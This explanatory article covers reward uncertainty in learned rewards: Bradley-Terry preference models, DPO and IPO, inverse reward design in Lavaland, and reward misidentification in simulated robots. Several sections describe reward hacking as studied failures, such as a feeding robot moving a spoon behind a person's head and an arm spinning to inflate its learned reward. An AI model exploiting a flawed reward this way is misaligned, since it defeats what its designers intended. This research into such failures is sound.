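# Reward uncertainty: when a learned reward is confident about options that people never judged

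## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and what the data leave open

Reward uncertainty is uncertainty about what a machine's goal should be. It arises in reinforcement learning, a way of training robots, vehicles and AI models. The system tries out actions and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect more reward. The reward is a number that a reward function assigns to each state, action or output. Whether training produces good results depends on whether high rewards go with outcomes that people want.

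In a few domains, a person can write down the reward function. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of chess, where the reward is 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for any other. Outside games this rarely works. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that nobody knows how to express a task like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg as a function of a robot's sensor readings. A simple formula that roughly captures the task often produces behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. People can recognise a clean table far more easily than they can define one, so engineers collect human judgements and fit a reward function to them. The fitted function, usually a neural network, is called a reward model.

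The judgements can be demonstrations, ratings or comparisons. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons. Contractors watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, typically within three to five seconds. They judged less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest. That ratio makes the method affordable, but it also means that nearly all the reward the system received was extrapolated from clips people had seen to behaviour they had not. Developers of language models use the same method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with two answers to one prompt instead of two clips.

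### From votes to numbers

A vote is not a number, so the method needs an assumption that links the two. Almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring one option to another depend only on the difference of their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The function σ is the logistic function, and the difference m is the reward margin. The odds in favour of A are e^m, so a margin of 0 gives A a 50% chance of being preferred, a margin of 2.2 gives 90%, and a margin of 4.6 gives 99%. Adding 100 to every reward does not change these probabilities, because only differences enter the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats reward modelling as logistic regression on reward differences, with rewards determined only up to a shift that can vary from prompt to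 prompt. The data leave this shift open, which is harmless when the system chooses among answers to the same prompt.

Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. In practice engineers minimise the cross-entropy loss,

L = − Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

where the sum runs over all votes. A vote costs 0.11 if the model gave the winner 90% and 2.30 if it gave the winner 10%. When people have compared a single pair many times, the loss is lowest where the predicted probability equals the share of votes.

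Such a prediction may be uncertain for two different reasons. *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Henning, 2026) gives the standard definitions. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not yet learned, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from things the inputs do not determine, such as people's disagreement or carelessness, and more data of the same kind will not remove it. Whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric depends on what is measured. If some people prefer a route by day and others by night, recording the hour lets the model learn a pattern that otherwise looks like noise.

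The probability in the Bradley-Terry formula expresses aleatoric uncertainty, but the formula has no way to represent epistemic uncertainty. A prediction of 50% may mean that a thousand people split evenly, or that nobody has judged a similar comparison. Standard reward models return only one score per option, so they cannot distinguish these cases. *RewardUQ* (2026) starts from this shortcoming and compares methods that do estimate uncertainty.

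### Three routes for a delivery robot

Take a delivery robot with three routes to the same door. Its engineers describe each route by two features, meaning measured properties from which the reward model computes a score: distance from cars, in some convenient unit, and the presence of children. The reward is a weighted sum,

r = w₁ × (distance from cars) + w₂ × (children nearby),

and both weights start at 0. The engineers ask people about routes A and B only, and nine answers in ten favour A.

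Route A is 2 units from cars and route B is 1, and neither has children nearby. The margin between them is w₁ × (2 − 1) + w₂ × (0 − 0), which equals w₁. The loss is lowest where σ(w₁) = 0.9, so the fitted w₁ is ln 9, about 2.2. The weight on children, w₂, is multiplied by zero, so its value doesn't affect the loss. Its gradient is exactly zero, and training leaves it at its starting value of 0.

Route C runs 5 units from cars and past some children. Its margin over A is 3 × 2.2 + 0, or 6.6, which gives odds of 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1. Nobody judged this pair, yet the fitted model is much more confident about it than about the one pair that people did judge, where it gives odds of 9 to 1.

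Two assumptions produce the 729, and neither of them came from a person. The weighted sum treats every extra unit of distance as equally valuable, though people compared only 1 unit with 2. And the weight on children is 0 because somebody had to start it somewhere. A weight of −20 fits the votes exactly as well:

| Route | Distance from cars | Children nearby | Reward if w₂ = 0 | Reward if w₂ = −20 |
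|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 11.0 | −9.0 |

Route C is the best of the three by a wide margin when w₂ = 0, and the worst by an even wider margin when w₂ = −20. Route A becomes better than C when w₂ falls below −6.6.

More votes on A and B tell us nothing more about w₂. They only improve the estimate of w₁, whose standard error is about 0.33 with a hundred votes and 0.03 with ten thousand. Holding back some votes as a test would not help either, because the two weightings make identical predictions on every A-or-B question. Preference data are sparse in this sense when they barely cover the options that matter, which can happen even in a very large dataset.

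One way to account for the uncertainty about w₂ is to start from a prior, a probability distribution over the weight before any votes come in, and use the votes to update it to a posterior. Suppose the prior for w₂ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The votes do not bear on w₂, so its posterior is the same as its prior. With w₁ held at 2.2, route C has a higher reward than route A whenever w₂ exceeds −6.6, which has a probability of about 75%. Averaged over the possible values of w₂, the chance of a person choosing C is about 74%, compared with 99.9% under the single fitted model.

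The 75% depends on the choice of prior, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a finding about the routes. A prior with standard deviation 3 gives 99%, and one with standard deviation 100 gives 53%. An engineer who suspects that people dislike robots near children might centre the prior on −10, which lowers the chance to 37%. Nobody can tell from the votes which prior is right, but the calculation makes the assumption explicit so that people can debate it.

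A prior centred on 0 also leaves the robot on route C if it maximises expected reward, because the average weight on children is still 0 and C still leads by 6.6. Uncertainty can change the robot's choice only if the decision rule takes it into account.

The same logic applies to a neural network, although no single parameter is labelled "children" and the starting values are random. Henning illustrates this with a model that predicts steering angles from recordings of human drivers. Many hypotheses agree on the road but differ off it, so the recordings can't be used to tell them apart. The hypothesis a trained network ends up with depends on its architecture, starting values and training details.

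### Three votes for the same option

The weight on children was free because nobody asked about it. A learned reward can also be more confident than the evidence supports about a pair that people did judge. Suppose three people compare two options and all three choose the first. The loss is 3 × log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. At m = 2 it is 0.38, at m = 5 it is 0.02, and at m = 10 it is 0.0001. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin fits best, and the longer training runs, the closer the predicted probability comes to 100%.

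Three votes do not justify that. If the true share of people who favour the first option were 80%, all three voters would still choose it 51% of the time. Statisticians have long known this problem as complete separation. *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (2008) describes it as common even in large samples with few predictors, and recommends a prior as the routine remedy, because a fit with a suitable prior always has a finite answer.

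The answer is finite, but it depends heavily on the prior. With a normal prior on the margin, centred on 0 with standard deviation 1, the most probable margin after three unanimous votes is 0.88, which corresponds to a preference of 71%. With standard deviation 10, it is 4.2, or 99%. For regression weights, the 2008 paper recommends a default Cauchy prior with scale 2.5, which is bell-shaped with heavy tails. Applied directly to the margin, this prior gives about 87%. The same three votes favour the first option in each case, but most of the confidence in that preference comes from the prior.

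Reward modellers use versions of this remedy. Christiano and colleagues penalised large parameters, which amounts to a normal prior on them, and tuned the penalty until the loss on held-out comparisons was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training comparisons. They also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, reasoning that people still make errors when one option is far better. That assumption caps every predicted preference at 95%. It does not by itself stop the margin from growing, because a larger margin still brings the prediction closer to the cap, so the parameter penalty is still needed to limit the margin.

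### Unanimous labels and the pull towards the starting point

An overconfident reward would matter less if something kept the policy from acting on it too eagerly. In the training of language models, that something is a penalty on distance from the starting policy. Training maximises

expected reward − τ × KL(policy, starting policy),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The starting model produces answers broadly like those that people compared, so staying close to it means staying where the reward model has some support. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, asked when this safeguard holds up. Their answer was that it can fail when the labels are unanimous.

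The policy that maximises the objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/τ). Suppose two answers start out equally likely and the reward margin between them is 2.2. The better answer ends at 90% when τ = 1 but only 55% when τ = 10, so a stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to its starting point. If the labels are unanimous, however, the Bradley-Terry model fits them best with an infinite margin. Dividing that margin by τ leaves it infinite, so the losing answer ends with probability zero however strong the penalty is.

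Azar and colleagues add that real datasets make this worse. Most pairs of answers receive only a few votes, so a true preference of 80% can easily look like 100%. Even when the votes are not unanimous, going from 90% to 99% on the logistic scale adds more to the margin than going from 50% to 90%.

Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF works as well as it does because its reward models are underfitted. Penalties like those of Christiano and colleagues keep the margins finite, which in turn restrains the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the method most exposed to the problem. It trains the policy directly on the comparisons, which is much simpler but removes the regularised reward model. DPO treats τ times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability to its starting probability as the reward, and uses this reward in the Bradley-Terry loss.

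Identity preference optimisation (IPO), their proposed repair, replaces the logistic loss with a squared error that pulls the gap between the two answers towards a finite target, 1/(2τ). If two answers start out equally likely and the preference is unanimous, DPO eventually gives the preferred answer a probability of 100% for every τ, while IPO gives it 51% for τ = 10, 62% for τ = 1 and 99% for τ = 0.1. They also ran both methods on a toy problem with three options and one vote per pair, where the first option beat both others. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all its probability on the winner at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the starting policy when the penalty was strong.

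*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that IPO sets the same target for every pair, so it pushes too hard on close calls and too gently on clear ones. The objection holds when each pair has one vote. With repeated votes, the targets average out, so a pair that splits nine to one gets 80% of the target of a unanimous pair. In a Bradley-Terry fit, by contrast, going from nine votes in ten to ten in ten raises the margin from 2.2 to infinity.

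### What later work has made of the argument

Azar and colleagues showed results only on toy problems. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, at seven penalty strengths each. GPT-4 judged the summaries. At a given penalty strength, IPO stayed closer to the starting model than the other two methods and deteriorated less, with little or no deterioration at the largest size. Across the experiments as a whole, though, quality under all three methods rose as the policy moved away from the starting model and then fell. With weak penalties, the peak often came after only a quarter of the data. The models were small and the judge was an AI, but the results support the theory about IPO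 and suggest that unanimous labels are only part of the problem.

The infinite margin is where training would end if it never stopped, but real training stops. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, study DPO on pairs that share no answers, with one vote per pair and a separate parameter for each answer. They prove that the penalty strength can slow the approach to the degenerate end point but cannot move it. The strength therefore matters in a finite run, and Kruzhilov (2026) measured its effect in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*. The coefficient that sets the penalty in DPO also multiplies the size of each training step, so with a very weak penalty the steps are very small and the policy hardly moves. In runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the distance from the starting policy was near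 zero at the weakest setting, peaked at 0.83 per token at a coefficient of 0.002, and fell to 0.54 at 0.01. The choice of optimiser can partly mask this effect. Because the coefficient doesn't control caution alone, a policy that stayed near its starting point may simply not have trained for long enough.

IPO does not solve the more serious problem of options that nobody judged. Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique best policy if the comparisons cover every option the policy can choose. Their appendix shows that with three options and votes on only two, infinitely many policies fit equally well. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticises IPO on the same point. It argues that IPO controls the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in a pair but not their total probability, and that the pull towards the starting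 policy can still fail because real data almost never supply enough constraints.

Rafailov and colleagues give a small example of route C. Two people compare the first two of three answers and disagree. DPO's loss is then at its minimum when the policy splits its probability evenly between those two answers, but also when it puts all its probability on the third answer, which neither person saw. In a slightly larger toy problem with a single comparison, all three of their methods moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data. Fisch and colleagues find that the best-fitting policies in their setting also include some that almost never produce the answers people preferred.

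Covering every option would not fully solve the problem either. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO can fail even with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. This happens when the policy has too few parameters to represent the reward, so the result depends on which pairs were compared most often. This problem is separate from scarce labels, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind will not fix it.

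Fisch and colleagues bring back the explicit reward model. They fit one to the votes, regularise it, and then train the policy so that its implied reward differences match the model's. Because the reward model may be wrong, they use a family of reward models and train against the worst case within it. This did about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data, and clearly better on biased data. The approach relies on at least one member of the family being a reasonable approximation of what people want, which the votes alone cannot ensure for an option like route C.

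## Inverse reward design: a robot meets terrain its designer left out

In the delivery example, the weight on children was left undetermined because nobody had asked about children. Writing the reward by hand leaves similar gaps, since a designer can only weigh the things she thinks of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way for a robot to account for these gaps when it plans. Researchers still build on the idea, and some have reused the paper's central example, a robot that comes across lava.

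In that example an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to cross a park and reach a target. She expects dirt paths and grass lawns, so she writes a reward that favours getting there quickly and keeping off the grass. Her tests go well. Then the robot goes to work somewhere with lava, which her reward does not penalise because she didn't think of it. The robot takes the shortest route, which runs through the lava.

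The lava example dramatizes an ordinary situation. In an interview with the podcast host Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell describes a company that tests household robots in a warehouse of mock living rooms. Its engineers adjust the reward until the robots behave well there. The company then puts the robots in real homes, which contain things that no mock room had.

### A stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, and they interpret it based on the environment she had in mind. In a park without lava, adding a heavy lava penalty to her reward would not change the robot's behaviour. Alice could not have told the two rewards apart by testing them there, so her writing one is no evidence against the other.

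They compare this to ordinary conversation. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. The listener works out the meaning from what the speaker could have said instead. Inverse reward design interprets a reward in the same way, starting from a model of how Alice chooses one.

The model assumes that she is a good designer but not a perfect one. She tends to write rewards that lead to behaviour she likes in the training environment:

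P(stated reward | w) ∝ exp(β × w·φ̃)

Here w is the vector of weights in Alice's true reward, which is a weighted sum of features. The vector φ̃ holds the average feature totals, such as the number of grass cells crossed, when the robot follows the stated reward in training. The product w·φ̃ is therefore how much that behaviour is worth to Alice. The number β measures how good a designer she is. At β = 0 she picks a reward at random, and at a very high β she always picks one of the best.

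Bayes' rule then turns the model around and gives a posterior over what Alice might want:

P(w | stated reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

The normalising constant Z(w) sums exp(β × w·φ) over all the rewards that Alice could have written, where φ holds the feature totals of the behaviour that each reward would produce. Without Z(w), the formula would give a high score to any w that makes everything look rewarding. Dividing by Z(w) means that a candidate w gains support only if the behaviour from Alice's chosen reward is good, under w, compared with the behaviour from the other rewards she could have written.

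For example, suppose a small park has two routes to the target, one over 6 dirt cells and one over 4 cells, 2 of which are grass. Every cell gives a reward of −1, and each grass cell adds an unknown weight g. Alice can write only two rewards, one that keeps the robot on the dirt and one that sends it over the grass, and she writes the first. With β = 1, the probability of that choice is σ(−2 − 2g), where σ is the logistic function that the Bradley-Terry model also uses. This probability is 98% if g = −3, 50% if g = −1 and 12% if g = 0, so her choice is fairly strong evidence that she dislikes grass.

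We can now add an unknown weight for lava. Neither route crosses any lava, so this weight drops out of both the numerator and Z(w), and its posterior is the same as its prior, just like the weight on children. The exact grass penalty that Alice typed doesn't matter, because any penalty that keeps the robot on the dirt gives it the same information.

### Two ways around the normalising constant

Real problems have far more than two possible rewards, so Z(w) sums over a very large or infinite set. Each term requires solving a planning problem to find out how the robot would behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations.

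The first method draws a finite sample of rewards, plans with each one, and adds up the results. It worked better when the sum also included the candidate w.

The second approximation replaces the alternative rewards with alternative trajectories, the routes the robot could take through the training environment. This turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that infers a reward from a person's demonstrations. The robot computes how it would behave in training under the reward Alice wrote, treats that behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times, and infers the reward she intended. β is higher when the robot assumes Alice is a better designer. The approximation fits the central idea well, because it uses the stated reward only as evidence of which behaviour is good in the training environment.

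### Why averaging drives through the lava

Maximising expected reward left the delivery robot on route C, and it fails in the same way here. Suppose the robot is in a new park and can take a 4-cell route with one lava cell or an 8-cell detour over dirt. If ℓ is the unknown weight on lava, the short route is worth −4 + ℓ and the detour is worth −8. When the prior for ℓ has a mean of 0, a robot that maximises expected reward drives through the lava, as does one that takes Alice's reward literally.

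When a reward is a weighted sum, planning with the average over many rewards is the same as planning with one reward that has the average weights, so the spread of the posterior has no effect. As Hadfield-Menell remarked to Filan, the robot has no reason to rule out that the strange red terrain is a magic carpet to the gold.

The robot in the 2017 paper plans for the worst case instead. It draws a set of weights from the posterior, finds each route's lowest score under those weights, and takes the route whose lowest score is highest. If the sampled lava weights are −12, −3, 4 and 11, the short route's lowest score is −16 and the detour's is still −8, so the robot takes the detour.

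Filan asked why a robot should plan this way when the textbook answer is to maximise expected utility. Hadfield-Menell replied that risk aversion substitutes for knowledge that the prior lacks. Some surprises are catastrophes or dead ends, and a symmetric bell curve over rewards does not represent that. Fatter tails would help only if the low tail alone were fatter. The small park example supports this, because averaging also avoids the lava if the prior mean for lava is below −4.

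Under the worst-case rule, the designer doesn't explicitly decide how bad unknown terrain is likely to be, but the number of samples the robot draws partly determines it. With a normal prior of standard deviation 10, the lowest of ten sampled lava weights is about −15 on average, and the lowest of a thousand is about −32. A robot that draws more samples will therefore accept longer detours, although it has learned nothing new about lava.

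The robot can find the worst sampled reward either for a whole trajectory or separately at each time step. Suppose a route crosses one lava cell and one ice cell, and the posterior sample contains only two rewards. One gives lava −10 and ice +10, and the other gives the reverse. Over the whole trajectory, the two cells add up to zero under either reward, so the route looks harmless. Step by step, the worst case is −10 for each cell, so the robot avoids the route.

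The step-by-step version is more pessimistic because no single reward in the sample penalizes both cells. It was also substantially more robust in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because their inference is approximate. The trajectory version works only if one sampled reward penalizes every kind of dangerous cell, and a limited sample may not include such a reward.

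### Rewards need a reference point

The lava example worked because every sampled reward gave the detour the same value, −8. In general, the sampled rewards may not give any option the same value, and then the worst case can depend on an arbitrary choice of zero point.

Suppose a single feature describes two actions, and a posterior sample contains two weights, 3 and −1. The feature value is 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. Subtracting 1 from both values is like measuring height from a rooftop instead of the street.

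| | Reward if w = 3 | Reward if w = −1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1, feature 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Action 2, feature 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 1 after the shift, feature 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 after the shift, feature −1 | −3 | 1 | −3 |

The shift changes the worst-case rule's choice from action 2 to action 1, although the actions are the same and the difference in reward between them is unchanged under each weight. Averaging favours action 1 by one point both before and after the shift. The worst-case rule favours whichever action has zero reward under every sampled weight, unless the other action has a higher reward under all of them.

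Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a form of this problem made his first risk-averse planner fail completely, and that it took him a long time to see why. Adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change which behaviour is best under it, so the inference had left each sampled reward with an arbitrary constant. If one of them has a constant of −100, that reward will be the lowest for every option, and the robot will follow it and ignore the rest.

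The remedy is to measure every reward function from a common baseline. "Inverse Reward Design" (2017) considers three. The first sets the value of the starting state to zero under every reward, so a very unsure robot tends to stay where it is. The second sets the value of the robot's average behaviour in training to zero, so an unsure robot tries to do what it would have done in training. The third compares each trajectory with the other trajectories available under the same reward. The training baseline did best in the preliminary comparison, probably because the test maps resembled the training map and the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route.

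Using a baseline removes the dependence on how the features are encoded, but it does not determine which baseline is right. In the table, the robot chooses action 2 when measuring from action 2, and action 1 when measuring from action 1. Hadfield-Menell concluded that the designer has to specify what the robot should do when it doesn't know what to do, because this cannot be derived from the posterior.

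### The Lavaland experiments

Lavaland is a simulated grid in which the robot moves one cell at a time in four directions. Apart from the target, the training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map is 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a robot that took the stated reward literally with robots that used one of the two approximations and planned for the worst case. They measured failure by the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

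In the two simpler conditions, the robot can recognise terrain directly. One is the lava story told above. The other models reward hacking, where a system collects reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The robot has two sensors, which agree about every cell in training. In the test, one sensor reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target. A literal robot whose reward relies on the second sensor may head for the lava. Relying on either sensor would have produced the same training behaviour, so the posterior does not favour either one, and the worst-case planner goes to a target on which both agree.

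The harder conditions remove the lava detector. Each cell produces 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depends on its terrain. The designer intends a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the raw-observation condition, she fits a linear function from the 50 numbers to those rewards, using 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains. In the classifier condition, she trains a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and assigns the intended rewards to its labels.

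The robots that used inverse reward design touched lava less often than the literal robot. The results with raw observations were similar to those in the simpler conditions, even though no feature represented lava. The rewards for dirt, grass and target are similar across many weightings of the 50 numbers, but the reward for lava varies, and the worst-case planner avoids cells whose reward varies.

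Every method did worse with classifier features. The classifier has no label for lava, so it labels each lava cell as dirt, grass or target. On a map with several lava cells, there is a good chance that it labels at least one as target. The inference also gets harder, because the robot plans its training behaviour on terrain that the classifier has already labelled, and the labelling removes much of the evidence that a cell is strange.

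These results show that the method can work in a setting that suits it. No person designed the rewards; the program drew them at random in the simpler conditions and used the fixed values above in the harder ones. Lava was also rare enough that the robot could usually go around it.

### What the robot loses, and what it has to assume

Worst-case planning avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. If the unknown cell in the small park held a pot of gold, the robot would make the same calculation and take the same detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and expect asking the designer follow-up questions to be the better use of the posterior.

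The method also fails if the true reward is not among the candidates. In Lavaland every candidate is a weighted sum of features. If those features were the red, green and blue values of each cell's colour, probably no weighted sum would come close to what Alice wants. The inference is slow because it has to solve planning problems repeatedly. The model of Alice also assumes that her errors are random, but real designers may repeat the same mistake.

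Two later papers challenge the method's assumptions about the designer. The more damaging objection seems to come from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), because engineers often write rewards that fail at the first attempt. The paper points out that inverse reward design needs a stated reward that already works nearly optimally, and that the rewards in its benchmarks do not. For example, a traffic system that maximises average speed may block the on-ramps to a motorway. If a reward misfires in the environment it was written for, the method will infer that the designer wanted the bad behaviour. Inverse reward design is therefore better suited to a reward that somebody has tested and corrected.

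Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, argue that there may be no single true reward to infer. In their example, a supervisor wants a robot to press the switch that leads to a safe state but is mistaken about which switch that is. Any reward that seems right to the supervisor then sends the robot to the unsafe state. This example depends on rewarding the robot for pressing a particular switch. A reward for reaching the safe state, which is closer to how Lavaland's rewards work, would succeed however the switches are wired. Still, inverse reward design assumes that the robot knows which environment the designer had in mind, and a designer who misunderstood that environment would mislead the robot.

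Mechergui and Sreedharan also tested a simplified version of inverse reward design on five kinds of grid problem. Their version left out the posterior, the computationally demanding part, and instead rewarded states that every optimal policy visits and penalised states that none visits. On average it violated between 0.9 and 6 of the user's expectations per problem, depending on the grid, but because of the simplification this is not much evidence about the full method.

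### The idea since 2017

The first follow-ups kept the posterior but stopped planning for the worst case. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, the method combines them into one posterior, and the robot plans with the average. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues narrowed the posterior by asking the designer questions, then also evaluated their robot by planning with the average. Using the average is reasonable if the extra evidence covers the features that matter. For terrain that appears in none of the environments or questions, the average still depends on the prior.

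Worst-case planning has returned in recent work on reward hacking. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, do not infer a posterior. They start from a stated reward and a reference policy, which is some existing way of behaving, and consider every reward function that has a given correlation, ρ, with the stated one in the situations the reference policy visits. The new policy maximises its reward under the worst of them. This comes down to maximising

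ρ × R − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − R²),

where R is the policy's average stated reward and χ² measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference policy. At ρ = 0.9 the penalty term has a weight of 0.44, and at ρ = 0.4 it has a weight of 0.92, so a less trustworthy reward keeps the policy closer to familiar behaviour.

Both main problems from Lavaland reappear here. Liu and colleagues give every reward function a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy. This supplies the common reference point and resembles the 2017 training baseline. The correlation places no limit on the reward where the reference policy never goes, so the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. To keep the policy from becoming too cautious, they also tried a version restricted to rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Its advantage shrank when the evaluation used features missing from training.

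Liu and colleagues tested the approach on traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a tomato-watering grid and language-model training. Their policies did better in the worst case than an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy, and remained competitive on the true reward. However, the worst-case scores exclude runs that enter situations the reference policy never visited, the equivalent of lava. They report separately how often this happens. A neural network has to detect these situations, and they caution that it may miss rare ones. The right value of ρ is also unknown in practice.

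*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for language models, averaging and worst-case planning are both limits of a single formula. The formula also allows milder forms of pessimism, such as subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty from the estimated reward.

Other researchers have taken up the 2017 suggestion to involve the designer. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that searches for environments where the current reward would do badly and shows them to the designer before deployment. *The Oversight Game* (2025) uses a version of Lavaland in which lava is added after training. The robot's original policy crosses all three lava regions, and the robot learns to ask a person for help on the way.

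## A feeding robot with 98% test accuracy and a wrong reward

The robot in Lavaland failed on a terrain that was missing from its training. A learned reward can also fail on features that appear in every training example, if two of them rise and fall together, as the readings of Lavaland's two sensors did. A reward model that relies on the wrong feature can still predict the votes very well. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem in simulated robots and measured how much harm it does.

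The experiments used three main tasks: a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target, a robot feeds a person with a spoon, and a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm. Each task has a programmed reward that serves as the true reward. The feeding reward goes up as the spoon nears the mouth and as food goes in, and it also accounts for spilled food and force on the person.

### Comparisons from a noisy expert

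To get recordings of good and bad behaviour, Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward and then mixed in random actions. At each step, the robot acted randomly with a probability of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1 and otherwise followed the expert, so the recordings ranged from expert feeding to entirely random movement. They paired 324 recordings in every possible way, which gives 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 comparisons, and labelled the recording with the higher true reward as the preferred one in each pair.

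A small neural network learned a reward from these comparisons using the Bradley-Terry model. It scores a recording by adding up the rewards at every time step. A new policy then trained for a million steps on the learned reward, with no access to the true one.

When such a policy performs badly, the learned reward may be wrong, or the training may have failed. Two checks help distinguish these causes. The first measures the reward model's accuracy on 1,770 comparisons among 60 new recordings, where low accuracy would suggest a poorly fitted model. The second uses the learned reward to score both the new policy and a policy trained on the true reward. If the new policy scores higher, reinforcement learning successfully optimized the learned reward, and the problem is the reward itself.

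The second check does catch other failures. In a simulated running task with the same number of comparisons, the new policy did poorly, and it also scored only 191 under the learned reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 816. Because the learned reward ranked the two policies correctly, Tien and colleagues attributed the failure to the reinforcement learning.

### Behind the head

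In the three main tasks, the checks pointed to the reward:

| Task | Test accuracy | Policy trained on | Learned reward | True reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 97.6% | learned reward | 277 | −27 | 60% |
| | | true reward | 124 | 129 | 99% |
| Reaching | 96.6% | learned reward | 45 | −43 | 10% |
| | | true reward | 3 | −6 | 83% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | learned reward | 17 | −47 | 1% |
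| | | true reward | 10 | 248 | 97% |

One feeding policy scored 277 on the learned reward and another scored 124, but the first was far worse by the true reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the margin of 153 gives odds of more than 10^66 to 1 in favour of the worse policy.

The main cause was the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Suppose we measure it along a line from front to back, with 0 at the mouth, negative numbers in front of the face and positive numbers behind it. The true reward is minus the distance from the mouth, so it is highest at 0 and falls on both sides. A simpler rule uses the signed position as the reward, so the reward keeps rising as the spoon moves back. Both rules give −3 at −3 and −1 at −1, but at +2 the true rule gives −2 and the simpler rule gives +2.

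Nearly all the recordings show the spoon in front of the face, where the two rules predict the same votes. The network learned something close to the simpler rule. Tien and colleagues confirmed this by calculating how the learned reward responds to a small change in each input. The reward kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth, when it should have started to fall, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the head and even behind it.

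In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Joint speed was slightly correlated with reward in the recordings, so the network gave it a small positive weight. Spinning produced speeds far beyond those in the recordings, so even this small weight produced a large reward. The same network had correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target.

The scratching robot turned the last part of its arm in circles near the itch. A real scratch requires touching the target, moving far enough from the previous point of contact and not pressing too hard. The network received all the measurements needed to detect a scratch but did not learn to combine them. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added a feature that recorded whether a scratch had taken place.

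### Why 52,326 comparisons were not enough

The feeding robot's success rate rose with more data, from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. The scratching robot's success rate never got much above 1%, although its reward model's test accuracy rose from 87% to 93%.

The network learns less from the comparisons than their number suggests. Every label follows from a ranking of the 324 recordings by true reward, so 323 comparisons between neighbours in that ranking would imply all the others. The recordings also all come from one expert with varying amounts of noise. Random actions may spill the food, but they are unlikely to produce a steady movement around the head. More recordings of this kind would mostly add detail about the space in front of the face.

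The test set has the same gap because its 60 recordings come from the same noisy expert. The 97.6% accuracy is therefore hardly any evidence about the behaviour a policy will find when it searches for high scores.

### Extra features, wrong labels and hidden food

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions to see what makes the problem worse. They first removed distractor features, which are inputs that have no effect on the true reward, such as joint angles and joint speeds in the reaching task. Performance improved almost in line with the number of distractors removed. Removing them did not help in the feeding task, because the spoon's position does affect the true reward there and the network had learned that effect incorrectly. An engineer can therefore delete every irrelevant input and still end up with the wrong reward.

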